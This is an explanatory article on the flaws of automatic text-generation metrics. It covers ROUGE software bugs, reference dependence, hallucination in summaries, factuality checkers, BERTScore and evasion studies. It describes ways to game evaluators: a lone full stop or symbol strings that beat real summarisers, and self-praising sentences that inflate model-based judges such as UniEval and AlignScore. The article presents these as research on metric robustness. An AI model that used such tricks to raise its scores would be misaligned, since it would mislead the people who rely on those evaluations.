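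Many researchers also used faulty software. Grusky compared 17 unofficial ROUGE packages with the original program on about 13,000 summaries and found errors in all but one. A Microsoft package commonly used to score image captions gave recall more weight than precision because its programmers had confused two settings. Of the papers that named their software, 76% used a package with errors. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers are affected, assuming faulty packages were equally common in papers that didn't name their software.

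An error in a package called AJ/pyrouge made Lead-3 appear to be the best system in the world. The package treated each character as a word, so "rise" and "fire" shared three of their four "words", and ROUGE-2 counted pairs of letters such as "th". As a result, any two English texts of similar length overlapped heavily.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3, original program | 40.34 | 17.55 | 36.58 |
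| BRIO, the best published model in the comparison | 47.78 | 23.55 | 44.57 |
| Lead-3, AJ/pyrouge | 73.89 | 55.80 | 73.89 |

A gain of more than 33 points would make most researchers suspicious, so this error probably fooled few people. Errors that add only a point or two are more troublesome, because they look like the progress expected from a new model. Grusky tested only one summarisation method on one dataset, and the effects would differ with other methods and datasets. Lead-3 isn't a bad summariser either, since journalists usually put the main points first. The experiment shows that a score can rise without the summaries improving or even changing.

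### What if someone else had written the reference?

Even with correct software and identical settings, a ROUGE score depends on whose summary serves as the reference. Most summarisation datasets have only one reference per document. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three datasets with several, so they could swap one person's summary for another's and see what changed. ROUGE was still the most popular reference-based metric in their survey of recent summarisation papers, 79% of which used it.

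SummEval contains 100 news articles, each with eleven human-written reference summaries. When each reference was scored against the others for the same article, the gap between the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores averaged about 35 points. The scores of the summarisation systems' outputs differed by less than 20 points.

Large differences on single articles might cancel out over a whole test set, as BLEU's designers argued for translation. Casola and colleagues therefore picked one reference at random for each article and ranked the systems by their average scores. They repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the averages.

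| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC 2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A correlation of 0.51 means that, ignoring ties, two rankings put roughly a quarter of system pairs in opposite orders. With 20 systems, and so 190 pairs, changing the references would reverse about 46 of them. For some choices of references, the two ROUGE-1 rankings on SummEval had a slightly negative correlation.

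The rankings for DUC 2004, by contrast, are stable. Casola and colleagues suspect that this is an artefact of its 75-character limit on summaries. The number of documents may matter too, since DUC had 489, against 100 for SummEval and 48 for GUMSum, and chance differences in wording are more likely to cancel out in a larger set. The figures for GUMSum and DUC are also less certain because four systems form only six pairs, and reversing one pair lowers the correlation by a third.

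More references made the rankings steadier. On SummEval, ROUGE needed between five and ten references per article, with each summary scored against the one it matched best, to become about as stable as the neural metric BERTScore was with one. But a stable metric can still be wrong. For example, ranking systems by summary length would give the same order whichever references were used.

Casola and colleagues also used SummEval to test the references that most research on CNN / Daily Mail relies on. They treated each article's original highlights as a candidate summary and scored them against ten summaries that other people wrote later. On the overlap metrics, the highlights scored below every system's output in all cases but one. This is partly because the highlights can include facts missing from the article or mention other articles. Yet a system's summary has to resemble these highlights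 to get a high ROUGE score on that dataset.

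## How did summaries that misstate their source go unnoticed?

ROUGE scores a summary without using the source article. This mattered little while most systems were extractive, meaning they built summaries by copying whole sentences from the article. A copied sentence can mislead, for example if its "he" now seems to refer to someone else, but it can't contain a name or number that the article lacks.

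From about 2015, researchers increasingly turned to abstractive systems, neural networks that write new sentences one word at a time. During training, such a network learns to give a high probability to each successive word of a human-written summary. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out that this goal doesn't necessarily reward faithfulness, which means saying only what the source supports. A network can learn that election reports usually mention a party and a year, and write fluent sentences that include them, without learning to take either from the article.

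Some of the training data made models more likely to invent details. XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, uses each article's introductory sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. Journalists often put facts in the introduction that they don't repeat later, such as a person's first name, so many of the training summaries contained details that were not in the source.

Copying text from the source gave some protection against factual errors. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had annotators check 2,250 summaries sentence by sentence. On CNN / Daily Mail, a network that could copy words from the article, and often copied entire sentences, made factual errors in 26% of its summaries, compared with 74% for a similar network that could not copy. On XSum, where copied sentences rarely resemble the reference,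 the copying design made errors in more than 96%.

Neither ROUGE nor the usual human ratings tested whether a summary agreed with its source, as Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues noted in *Neural Text Summarization* (2019). Researchers only sometimes asked people to rate summaries, and usually for relevance and fluency. ROUGE scores gave little sign of the problem. The best of the 13 systems Kryściński and colleagues compared had a ROUGE-1 score of 41.6 on CNN / Daily Mail, barely above the 40.2 for copying an article's first three sentences, and they described progress as stagnant. Two years later, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues wrote in *SummaC* (2021) that new models were setting ROUGE records every few months.

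### What did annotators find?

Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 summaries by abstractive systems, looking only for factual errors, and found them in 60. One source article reported that Brady Olson, a teacher at North Thurston High School, had tackled a student who opened fire. According to the summary, Olson "opened fire on Monday morning". The name, the school and the day are all correct, so the sentence shares many words with any accurate account of the event.

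In a separate test, five people rated each of the 13 systems' summaries of 100 articles for consistency with the source. The correlation between these ratings and the ROUGE scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the ROUGE variant. Using more references didn't raise the correlation, which was at most 0.03 with ten per article.

To find where the errors came from, Maynez and colleagues gave trained annotators five summaries of each of 500 XSum articles, four by neural systems and one by the BBC journalist. The annotators marked every span of text that the article did not support, and sorted these hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, as when a summary calls the mayor's rival the mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article doesn't contain. Paraphrases and reasonable inferences didn't count as hallucinations.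 The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

| Summary by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 30.0 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 30.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 32.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 38.4 |
| BBC journalist | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not applicable |

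BertS2S, which started from a network already trained on general text, had the best ROUGE score and the fewest hallucinations. Its ROUGE-1 score was more than 8 points higher than PtGen's, but its share of summaries with hallucinations was only about 2 points lower. TranS2S also had a higher ROUGE-1 score than PtGen, but its summaries contained hallucinations more often.

The journalists' figure reflects a strict definition of hallucination. Any statement the article didn't support counted, even if it was true, as the journalists' additions presumably were. The systems' additions were mostly false. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check the summaries with hallucinations. For BertS2S, all three annotators confirmed only about one in nine of these summaries as factual.

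XSum was also an unusually hard test. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92% of the XSum summaries they examined, but in 43% of those for CNN / Daily Mail. All of these systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe today's language models.

Readers can miss such errors too. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found in *FEQA* that annotators agreed less often about whether the more abstractive XSum summaries were faithful, and suggested that errors in them are harder for people to catch.

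### ROUGE and entailment as guides to faithfulness

One of the articles in the study by Maynez and colleagues reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP, had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. His likely Labour rival was Sadiq Khan, and the mayor at the time was Boris Johnson. The table quotes from four machine summaries of the article.

| System | Text | Errors | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
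| PtGen | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London" | party, first name, result | 45.7 |
| TranS2S | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate" | Khan's past office, winner | 35.3 |
| GPT-Tuned | "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" | surname, party | 42.4 |
| BertS2S | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" | none | 66.7 |

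ROUGE-1 gave the correct summary the highest score. But it gave PtGen's sentence 45.7, even though that sentence gets the party, the name and the result wrong. The best system in the study averaged 38.4, so anyone looking at the score alone would have taken the sentence for a good summary. ROUGE-2 gave it only 6.1.

The GPT-Tuned summary also mentioned "2016", which was correct but appeared only in the reference, not in the article. ROUGE would have counted it as a match. When a reference contains details that are not in the article, a system can raise its score by guessing them.

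Maynez and colleagues compared ROUGE with a test of entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Researchers had already trained neural networks to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither, a task known as natural language inference. Maynez and colleagues used the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The resulting probability of entailment had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.19 for BERTScore.

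They then used the entailment score to choose the best of the four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for BertS2S alone to 31.5%, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. Some loss was likely because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores. Still, a researcher who relied on ROUGE would have rejected the more faithful summaries. Entailment is also a poor measure on its own, since an article always entails its own first sentence, even if that sentence is unimportant. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommended combining it with a reference-based metric.

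### Does the article entail the summary?

The checks that researchers built in response compare the summary with its source. They fall into two main families, one based on entailment and the other on questions. Suppose that an article reads:

> Tom Reed rescued twelve guests from a flooded hotel in Brackley on Sunday. Lena Ortiz, who manages the hotel, had raised the alarm at dawn. Two guests went to hospital.

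A system summarises it with one false sentence:

> Lena Ortiz rescued twelve guests from a flooded hotel in Brackley on Sunday.

FactCC is an entailment check that reads the whole article together with one summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) had no large collection of labelled errors to train it on, so in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* they created training examples from sentences in news articles. They paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back, and labelled the results consistent. To produce inconsistent sentences, they swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed a "not". The false sentence about Lena Ortiz is the kind of error a name swap would produce, so FactCC should reject it.

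On 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summaries, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%. This measure averages the success rates on consistent and inconsistent sentences, so guessing gives 50%. An ordinary inference model scored 52%. The summaries' errors included a sentence that gave a quadriplegic man his mother's name and another that moved the creation of the game "Space Invaders" from the late 1970s to 1970.

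Laban and colleagues traced the ordinary models' poor results to the length of the input, because the models had been trained on pairs of single sentences but were given whole articles. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence.

Their method, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and tests every pair. In the simpler version, each summary sentence keeps the score of the article sentence that supports it best, and the program averages these scores. For the summary that had received 0.91, the best scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04:

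SummaC = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

For the hotel summary, the scores against the three article sentences might be 0.06, 0.02 and 0.00. SummaC would keep the highest, 0.06, and because the summary has only one sentence, that would be its final score.

A second version of SummaC uses all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy across six collections of human-labelled summaries, while FactCC averaged 62.8%. FactCC did well on its creators' test data but scored between 57.6% and 63.1% on the other five collections, so its training on artificial errors carried over poorly to other data.

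Checking a summary against one article sentence at a time can, however, miss support that is spread across several. "Tom Reed rescued twelve guests after Lena Ortiz raised the alarm" is true, but it combines two sentences of the article, and neither entails it alone. FactCC was designed to read the whole article partly for this reason. The problem seems to have been small, at least for news. When Laban and colleagues compared summary sentences with two article sentences at a time, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

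### Do both texts give the same answers?

The other family treats a summary as a set of answers. QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) presented in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, starts by picking out names and noun phrases in the summary. One neural network writes questions to which these are the answers. Another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article, and the program measures how many words the two answers share. The score is the average over all the questions. QAGS normally asks 20, but four are enough to show how it would treat the hotel summary:

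| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rescued twelve guests? | Lena Ortiz | Tom Reed | 0 |
| How many guests did Lena Ortiz rescue? | twelve | twelve | 1 |
| Where was the flooded hotel? | Brackley | Brackley | 1 |
| When did the rescue take place? | Sunday | Sunday | 1 |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75, even though the summary credits the wrong person with the rescue. The three correct details dilute the error.

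The second question causes a further problem because it repeats the summary's mistake. According to the article, Ortiz didn't rescue anyone, so the question has no answer, but a question-answering network may still pick out "twelve" because the rest of the question fits so well. Maynez and colleagues saw this happen with real summaries, and their own question-based check correlated with faithfulness at only 0.04.

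If the network correctly finds no answer, the score falls to 0.5, but the check then flags "twelve", which is the right number. Designers had promoted question-based checks partly because mismatched answers were supposed to show where an error lay. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that the checks were extremely poor at locating errors. After a study with human-quality questions, they concluded that stronger models would not simply fix the problem.

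QuestEval, by Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, adds questions written from the article to find out whether the summary covers the important points. Its precision P is the same kind of average that QAGS calculates. Its recall R uses the article's questions:

R = (sum of W × probability that the summary contains an answer) / (sum of W)

A separate network estimates W, the importance of a question, from the questions that human summaries tend to answer. The final score is 2PR / (P + R).

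Suppose the hotel article produces six equally important questions. The summary offers an answer to the four about the rescue, but not to who raised the alarm or how many guests went to hospital. Recall is then 4/6, and with a precision of 0.75 the score is 0.71. The correct sentence, which names Tom Reed as the rescuer, would score 0.80. The gap is small partly because recall only measures whether the summary contains an answer, so "Who rescued the guests?" counts as answered even though the answer is wrong. Scialom and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but accepted it because comparing words would have rejected correct answers such as "ACL" for "Association for Computational Linguistics".

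The first results looked strong. On CNN / Daily Mail, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements of consistency, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2. On another set of summaries from that dataset, QuestEval reached 0.42, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-1 with eleven reference summaries.

### How did the checks compare?

Each new check came with its own test data, which made the published figures hard to compare. Pagnoni and colleagues built the FRANK dataset to serve as a common test. Annotators judged each sentence and classified any error they found, for example as a wrong name, a wrong relation or a statement from outside the article. Pagnoni and colleagues also adjusted the correlations for differences between systems and datasets, because otherwise a check could look good merely by giving low scores to everything from XSum.

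A year later, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) combined eleven datasets in *TRUE*, covering summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification. Each check's score is the percentage chance that it rates a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one, so guessing scores 50. The table shows the average over nine of the datasets. They also tested Q², another question-based method, and an inference model with 11 billion parameters.

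| Check | Method | FRANK correlation | TRUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | overlap with the reference | 0.14 | not in the main comparison |
| BERTScore (precision) | neural similarity to the source | 0.27 | 71.4 |
| FactCC | entailment | 0.20 | 66.7 |
| SummaC | entailment | not tested | 81.4 |
| Large inference model | entailment | not tested | 81.5 |
| QAGS | questions | 0.06 | not tested |
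| QuestEval | questions | not tested | 71.4 |
| Q² | questions | not tested | 80.7 |

On FRANK, QAGS did worse than ROUGE-1, the kind of metric it was meant to improve on. Even on the CNN / Daily Mail part, its correlation was only 0.13, compared with 0.55 in its original test on that dataset. The adjustment for differences between systems can't fully explain the drop, because the original test used the output of a single system. When Scialom and colleagues ran their own version of QAGS on a third set of summaries, they got 0.20. The original result evidently depended heavily on which summaries Wang and colleagues had tested.

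How well the checks worked also depended on the type of error. FactCC's correlation fell from 0.36 on CNN / Daily Mail to 0.07 on XSum, where many errors came from adding information that wasn't in the article. Its artificial training data didn't include errors in the links between sentences, such as a wrong cause or order of events, and it was nearly useless at finding them. On CNN / Daily Mail, both entailment checks and QAGS were better at finding the mistakes of older systems than those of systems built on pretrained networks, whose summaries researchers most needed to test.

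Controlled experiments with planted errors had given more favourable results. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) found that question-based checks generally performed well, though many of the other metrics it tested were worse at detecting errors that didn't involve names.

TRUE showed that large models could make both approaches work much better. Averaging the scores of SummaC, Q² and the large inference model raised the result to 86.0, which suggests that the three made different mistakes. All three did worse on sources longer than about 200 words. They also missed small errors in otherwise accurate texts. For example, none of them caught the claim that "philately" is a French word, although the source called it the English version of one. But of 80 cases counted as errors for all three methods, 35 seemed to have the wrong human label.

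### What were the checks responding to?

A check can agree with human judgements without testing whether claims are true. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that density, a simple measure of how much a summary copies from its source, agreed with human judgements about as well as trained faithfulness metrics did. Copied text is usually faithful, so a check that rewards copying will often be right. But it would approve the false sentence about Lena Ortiz, which copies eleven words in a row, and could reject an accurate paraphrase.

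In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested newer checks, including on summaries by large language models. They trained a small classifier to predict the human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if the classifier was confidently wrong. All six checks they examined did worse on the hard summaries, and the scores of QuestEval and SummaC dropped sharply.

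The researchers also used pairs of summaries in which a person had corrected the factual errors with as few changes as possible. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. Adding the empty phrase "the document discusses" to a summary, however, raised its scores from SummaC and three specialised models by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. In one example, chosen because the increase was large, the AlignScore model's score for a sentence about the release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after the researchers added a statement that the summary agreed with the document.

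The sixth check was GPT-4o-mini, a general language model prompted to score consistency. It was the most reliable of the six, and the added phrases hardly affected it, but it tended to rely on what it had learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements, so a summary had to repeat those statements to be faithful. It preferred the unfaithful summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. The rate is low, but it matters for fiction, disputed claims and recent news, where the source may differ from what the model has learned.

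### Factuality checking in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, using language models to check other models' output had become common. In *Hallucination to Truth*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 papers on fact-checking with language models, published between September 2022 and August 2025, and found that researchers still used BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR alongside the newer methods. They also criticised the usual practice of reporting how often a check labels a claim correctly, because a true-or-false verdict hides partial errors and faulty reasoning.

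*QFS-Composer* (April 2026), which presents a summarisation system for languages with few resources, also still described the older checks QAGS and QuestEval as evaluation frameworks. Researchers working on such languages may have fewer checks to choose from, since a specialised check needs training data. But the poor results for QAGS and QuestEval came from English, and a version for another language would need its own comparison with human judgements.

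The results for GPT-4o-mini probably understate what a current model can do, since it was small even by 2024 standards. A stronger model should find more of the subtle errors, but it will also have learned more facts, so researchers still need to test it on sources that contradict those facts.

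## Do neural metrics recognise changes of meaning?

Researchers developed neural metrics mainly to credit synonyms and paraphrases, which BLEU and ROUGE treat as mismatches. Penalising a wrong number or a missing "not" is a different task. A model that represents "imported" and "foreign" as similar may also represent "safe" and "dangerous" as similar, and a sentence that uses the wrong word can then get almost full marks.

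### How BERTScore works

Overlap metrics can fail on very simple paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because "people like" is an exact match. They also barely penalise a candidate that swaps cause and effect, turning "A because B" into "B because A", if A and B are long phrases. The BERTScore metric was an attempt to fix both problems.

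The program first runs each text through a language model such as BERT, which learned by guessing hidden words from the words around them. The model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" has different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors x and y:

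cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each token of the reference, the program finds the most similar token of the candidate. The average of these similarities is the recall, R. Precision, P, starts from the candidate's tokens instead:

R = (sum of each reference token's highest similarity to any candidate token) / (number of reference tokens)

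P = (sum of each candidate token's highest similarity to any reference token) / (number of candidate tokens)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

Unlike BLEU, the formula has no clipping, so it can pair one candidate token with many reference tokens. It also pairs every token with another, however poor the match.

An optional setting gives rare words more weight. The weight of a token is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so a token found in every sentence has zero weight. This makes names and technical terms more important, but it gives little weight to "not", which is a common word.

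BERTScore is still widely used to compare translation systems, according to *REBEAL* (2026), although newer metrics outperformed it in WMT's 2024 metrics comparison.

### How BLEURT and COMET work

Zhang and colleagues did not train BERTScore's language model for evaluation, a step that BLEURT and COMET add. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes BLEURT as a pretrained language model trained further on texts rated by people. BLEURT takes the candidate and the reference as input and predicts the rating a person would give. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its predictions and the real ratings.

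COMET also takes the source sentence as input. The 2022 version, COMET-22, turns the source, the candidate and the reference into one vector each and predicts a rating from the three. It builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and its training data include ratings from the WMT evaluations of 2017 to 2019. A related metric, CometKiwi, compares the candidate only with the source. Researchers call this reference-free approach quality estimation.

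The extra training addresses a weakness of both BLEU and BERTScore, whose formulas fix in advance how much each mismatch lowers the score. A model trained on ratings can learn that people penalise a missing "not" more than a missing "the". Including the source can also help when the reference is a loose translation. But the model can learn how serious such errors are only if its training data contain enough of them and the raters noticed them. Zhang and colleagues raised a similar concern about earlier trained metrics, which needed expensive human ratings and risked working poorly on new kinds of text.

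### Why opposites can look alike

Language models can confuse opposites partly because of how they learn. In "The hospital said the medicine was … for children", the missing word could be "safe", "unsafe" or "dangerous". Words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors. Other examples are "Monday" and "Tuesday", "twelve" and "twenty", and the surnames of two politicians. The surrounding words also affect a word's vector, so a "not" changes the vector of the "safe" that follows it, but the change may be small. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that pretrained language models can be insensitive to negation and to shuffled word order.

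In BERTScore, averaging dilutes the error further. Take again the 20-token sentence about a medicine that is not safe for young children, and a candidate that lacks the "not". Suppose that the 19 shared tokens have a similarity of 0.98, slightly below 1 because their contexts differ, and that the best partner for "not" has a similarity of 0.85:

R = (19 × 0.98 + 0.85) / 20 ≈ 0.97

P = 0.98

BERTScore ≈ 0.98

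A correct paraphrase whose tokens had an average similarity of 0.93 would score 0.93. The dangerous sentence without "not" would still score higher, at about 0.95, even if "not" had a similarity of 0. These similarities are invented, but in any sentence of 20 tokens, one token can lower recall by at most 0.05. The paraphrase would still score much higher than it did under BLEU, which gave it 0.17 and the sentence without "not" 0.86.

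BLEURT and COMET don't average the similarities of individual tokens, so one word could in principle change their scores a lot. But they start from the same kind of language model as metrics that do average them. When researchers used COMET to choose between candidate translations, some of the chosen translations contained wrong numbers and names.

### A full stop as a summary

Submitting a single punctuation mark may be the easiest way to get a high BERTScore for a summary. In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) found that a full stop alone averaged about 0.892 with BERTScore's default settings. SimCLS, the best of the six summarisation systems in their comparison, averaged 0.8885 on CNN / Daily Mail.

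The formula suggests how this can happen. When the candidate is a lone full stop, precision is high because most references also contain a full stop. For recall, every word of the reference is matched to that full stop. Recall would be very low if unrelated tokens had similarities near 0, but in practice BERTScore's values fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale. For example, a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.84 would give a score of 0.89.

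Mu and Lim also wanted a text that would fool ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore at the same time. They built it from two parts:

- **Fragments for ROUGE and METEOR.** A small neural network predicted which of the article's words would appear in the reference. A program then copied the longest runs of those words from the article, stopping when no run of at least three words was left. One result included "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The. Former England star Andrew."
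- **Symbols for BERTScore.** A search program started with random strings of symbols, kept those that scored best against a real summary, and recombined and altered them for up to 2,000 rounds. After repeating this for a handful of summaries, it had a string that scored well against almost any text.

They placed the symbols before the fragments. ROUGE ignores symbols, so it scored only the fragments. BERTScore's language model accepts at most 512 tokens, so with enough symbols in front, the fragments had no effect on its score. BERTScore values in the table are multiplied by 100.

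| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Symbols and fragments of three or more words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| Symbols and fragments of two or more words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

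Both versions of the junk text beat SimCLS on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, although the first by only a few hundredths of a point. Neither matched SimCLS on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. On BERTScore, the junk text beat three of the six real systems.

No genuine summariser would produce such output, and anyone who looked at it would notice. Mu and Lim acknowledge that the attack is crude and that a check for long strings of symbols would stop it. They also tried two grammar-based defences on 100 articles. A grammar-correction program rated the junk worst of all the outputs, but a comparison of grammatical relations with those in the reference placed it above two real summarisers. They did not attack BLEURT or COMET.

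We learn more about BERTScore's everyday use from the full stop than from the elaborate attack. The scores of the six real systems span only 2.4 points out of 100, and the full stop, which has no content, scores higher than all of them.

### What rescaling changes

Zhang and colleagues knew that BERTScore used only a small part of its scale, and they offered a correction. They paired a million random sentences with other random sentences and averaged the scores. This average, b, is the score to expect from two texts that have nothing to do with each other. The rescaled recall is:

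rescaled R = (R − b) / (1 − b)

Precision and the combined score are rescaled in the same way. If b were 0.83, the pointer-generator system's score of 0.864 would become 0.20, SimCLS's 0.8885 would become 0.34, and the lone full stop's 0.892 would become 0.36.

Zhang and colleagues intended rescaling only to make the scores easier to read. Unrelated texts now score about 0, and the differences between systems look larger. But the formula applies the same subtraction and division to every score, so the order stays the same and the full stop still comes first.

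### Changing one thing at a time

Correlation with human ratings can't show which errors a metric misses, because real outputs differ in many ways at once. A perturbation test makes a known change to a text and checks whether the score changes as it should. Deleting "not" should greatly lower an adequacy score but barely affect a fluency score. Replacing "said" with "stated" should barely affect either.

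Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, applied this idea to 25 metrics, six kinds of task and 18 criteria such as fluency and coverage. They changed texts using 34 templates, according to *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), and compared how each metric's score changed with how a person's score would change. The metrics were not robust even to simple perturbations, and their scores disagreed with people's. On most tasks, no metric correlated well with human ratings on every criterion.

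Human ratings on one criterion often didn't correlate with ratings on another. A text can be fluent but inadequate, so a metric that closely tracks ratings of fluency may be a poor measure of adequacy. Sai and colleagues therefore argued against validating metrics on a single rating of overall quality. However, their conclusion covers metrics of many designs and doesn't establish that neural metrics miss as much as BLEU.

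Tianxing He and colleagues designed a test for metrics built on language models. For translation, they used 1,000 German sentences, each with two human translations. One translation served as the reference and the other as the candidate, which gave a baseline score. They then damaged the candidates and scored them again. A metric failed if the average score did not fall. For summaries, they used 100 CNN / Daily Mail articles, with the original highlights as candidates and ten other human summaries as references.

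The table lists some of the failures they found.

| Change to the candidate | Metrics that failed |
|---|---|
| End cut off | BERTScore (precision and combined score), COMET without a reference, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L |
| Source text copied as the output | BERTScore (recall), COMET without a reference |
| Articles such as "the" removed | COMET without a reference |
| Punctuation altered | ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L |

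BERTScore's failures follow from its formulas. Cutting off the end of a summary adds nothing wrong, so precision needn't fall, and it can rise if the last sentence was the least like the references. Recall stays high when a summary copies the entire article, because nothing is left out. A researcher who reports only one score will miss one of these faults.

MAUVE compares a collection of machine texts with a collection of human ones, representing each text by the vector of its last token. In its default version, replacing ten tokens at the start of each text with random ones lowered the score by 1.3%, while doing the same at the end lowered it by 99.4%. This version uses the language model GPT-2, which gives most weight to nearby words, so little information from the start of a text reaches the last token. With RoBERTa instead of GPT-2, random tokens in any position lowered the score by about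 90% or more.

UniEval prompts a language model with questions such as whether a text is a coherent summary, and bases the score on the probability of the answer "yes". He and colleagues tested it on a text that consisted only of the claim that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. UniEval gave this text an overall score of 0.905, compared with 0.864 for the human summaries. ROUGE-L, an older metric based on overlap, gave it 0.126, less than half the human summaries' 0.286, so an overlap metric can be a useful check on a neural one.

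Several metrics did well. The study lists no failures for BLEURT or for the version of COMET that uses a reference. The translation and summarisation metrics also gave low scores to random strings of common phrases, but two metrics for open-ended writing, which measure how predictable a text is, rated those strings above real paragraphs. The test was easy to pass, though, because any drop in the average score was enough, as in Karpinska and colleagues' test of BLEU.

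### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a collection of test cases that target a particular weakness in metrics. Each case contains a source sentence, one or more candidate translations and usually a reference translation, and its designer knows how a good metric should score the candidates. WMT regularly runs a contest for such sets. Research teams submit test cases, metric developers score them without knowing which errors to expect, and the teams then analyse the scores.

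ACES, which appeared in 2022 and again in 2023, is one of the broadest of these collections. It covers 68 types of error in many language pairs (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025, *MSLC25*). One of its tests gives metrics a candidate in the wrong language, which was particularly hard for metrics that work without a reference. These metrics can compare a German source with an English translation because multilingual language models give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. For the same reason, an untranslated sentence can look like an excellent translation.

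CoDrift, a test set from the WMT25 contest in November 2025, contains 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent text unrelated to the source. Its designers used language models to write the continuations, varying their length and how closely they stayed on topic. Lavie and colleagues report that well-known metrics, including CometKiwi and MetricX, often gave such translations high scores. MetricX, like COMET, is a neural metric trained on human ratings. The metrics scored the translations without a reference, so the results don't show how much one would have helped.

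Another set, GAMBIT+, tests whether a score changes when it shouldn't. Its source sentences mention people without specifying their gender, such as "the doctor" in English. Each has two translations into a language with grammatical gender, one masculine and one feminine, which should get almost the same score. The difference between the two scores was statistically significant for every metric analysed. On the set's normalised measure, the average gap was more than 100% for UvA-MT and more than 70% for rankedCOMET, but under 4% for the Polycand metrics. Most metrics gave higher scores to masculine translations overall, but often scored feminine ones higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners. A metric's score can therefore change more in response to a difference that isn't an error than to one that is.

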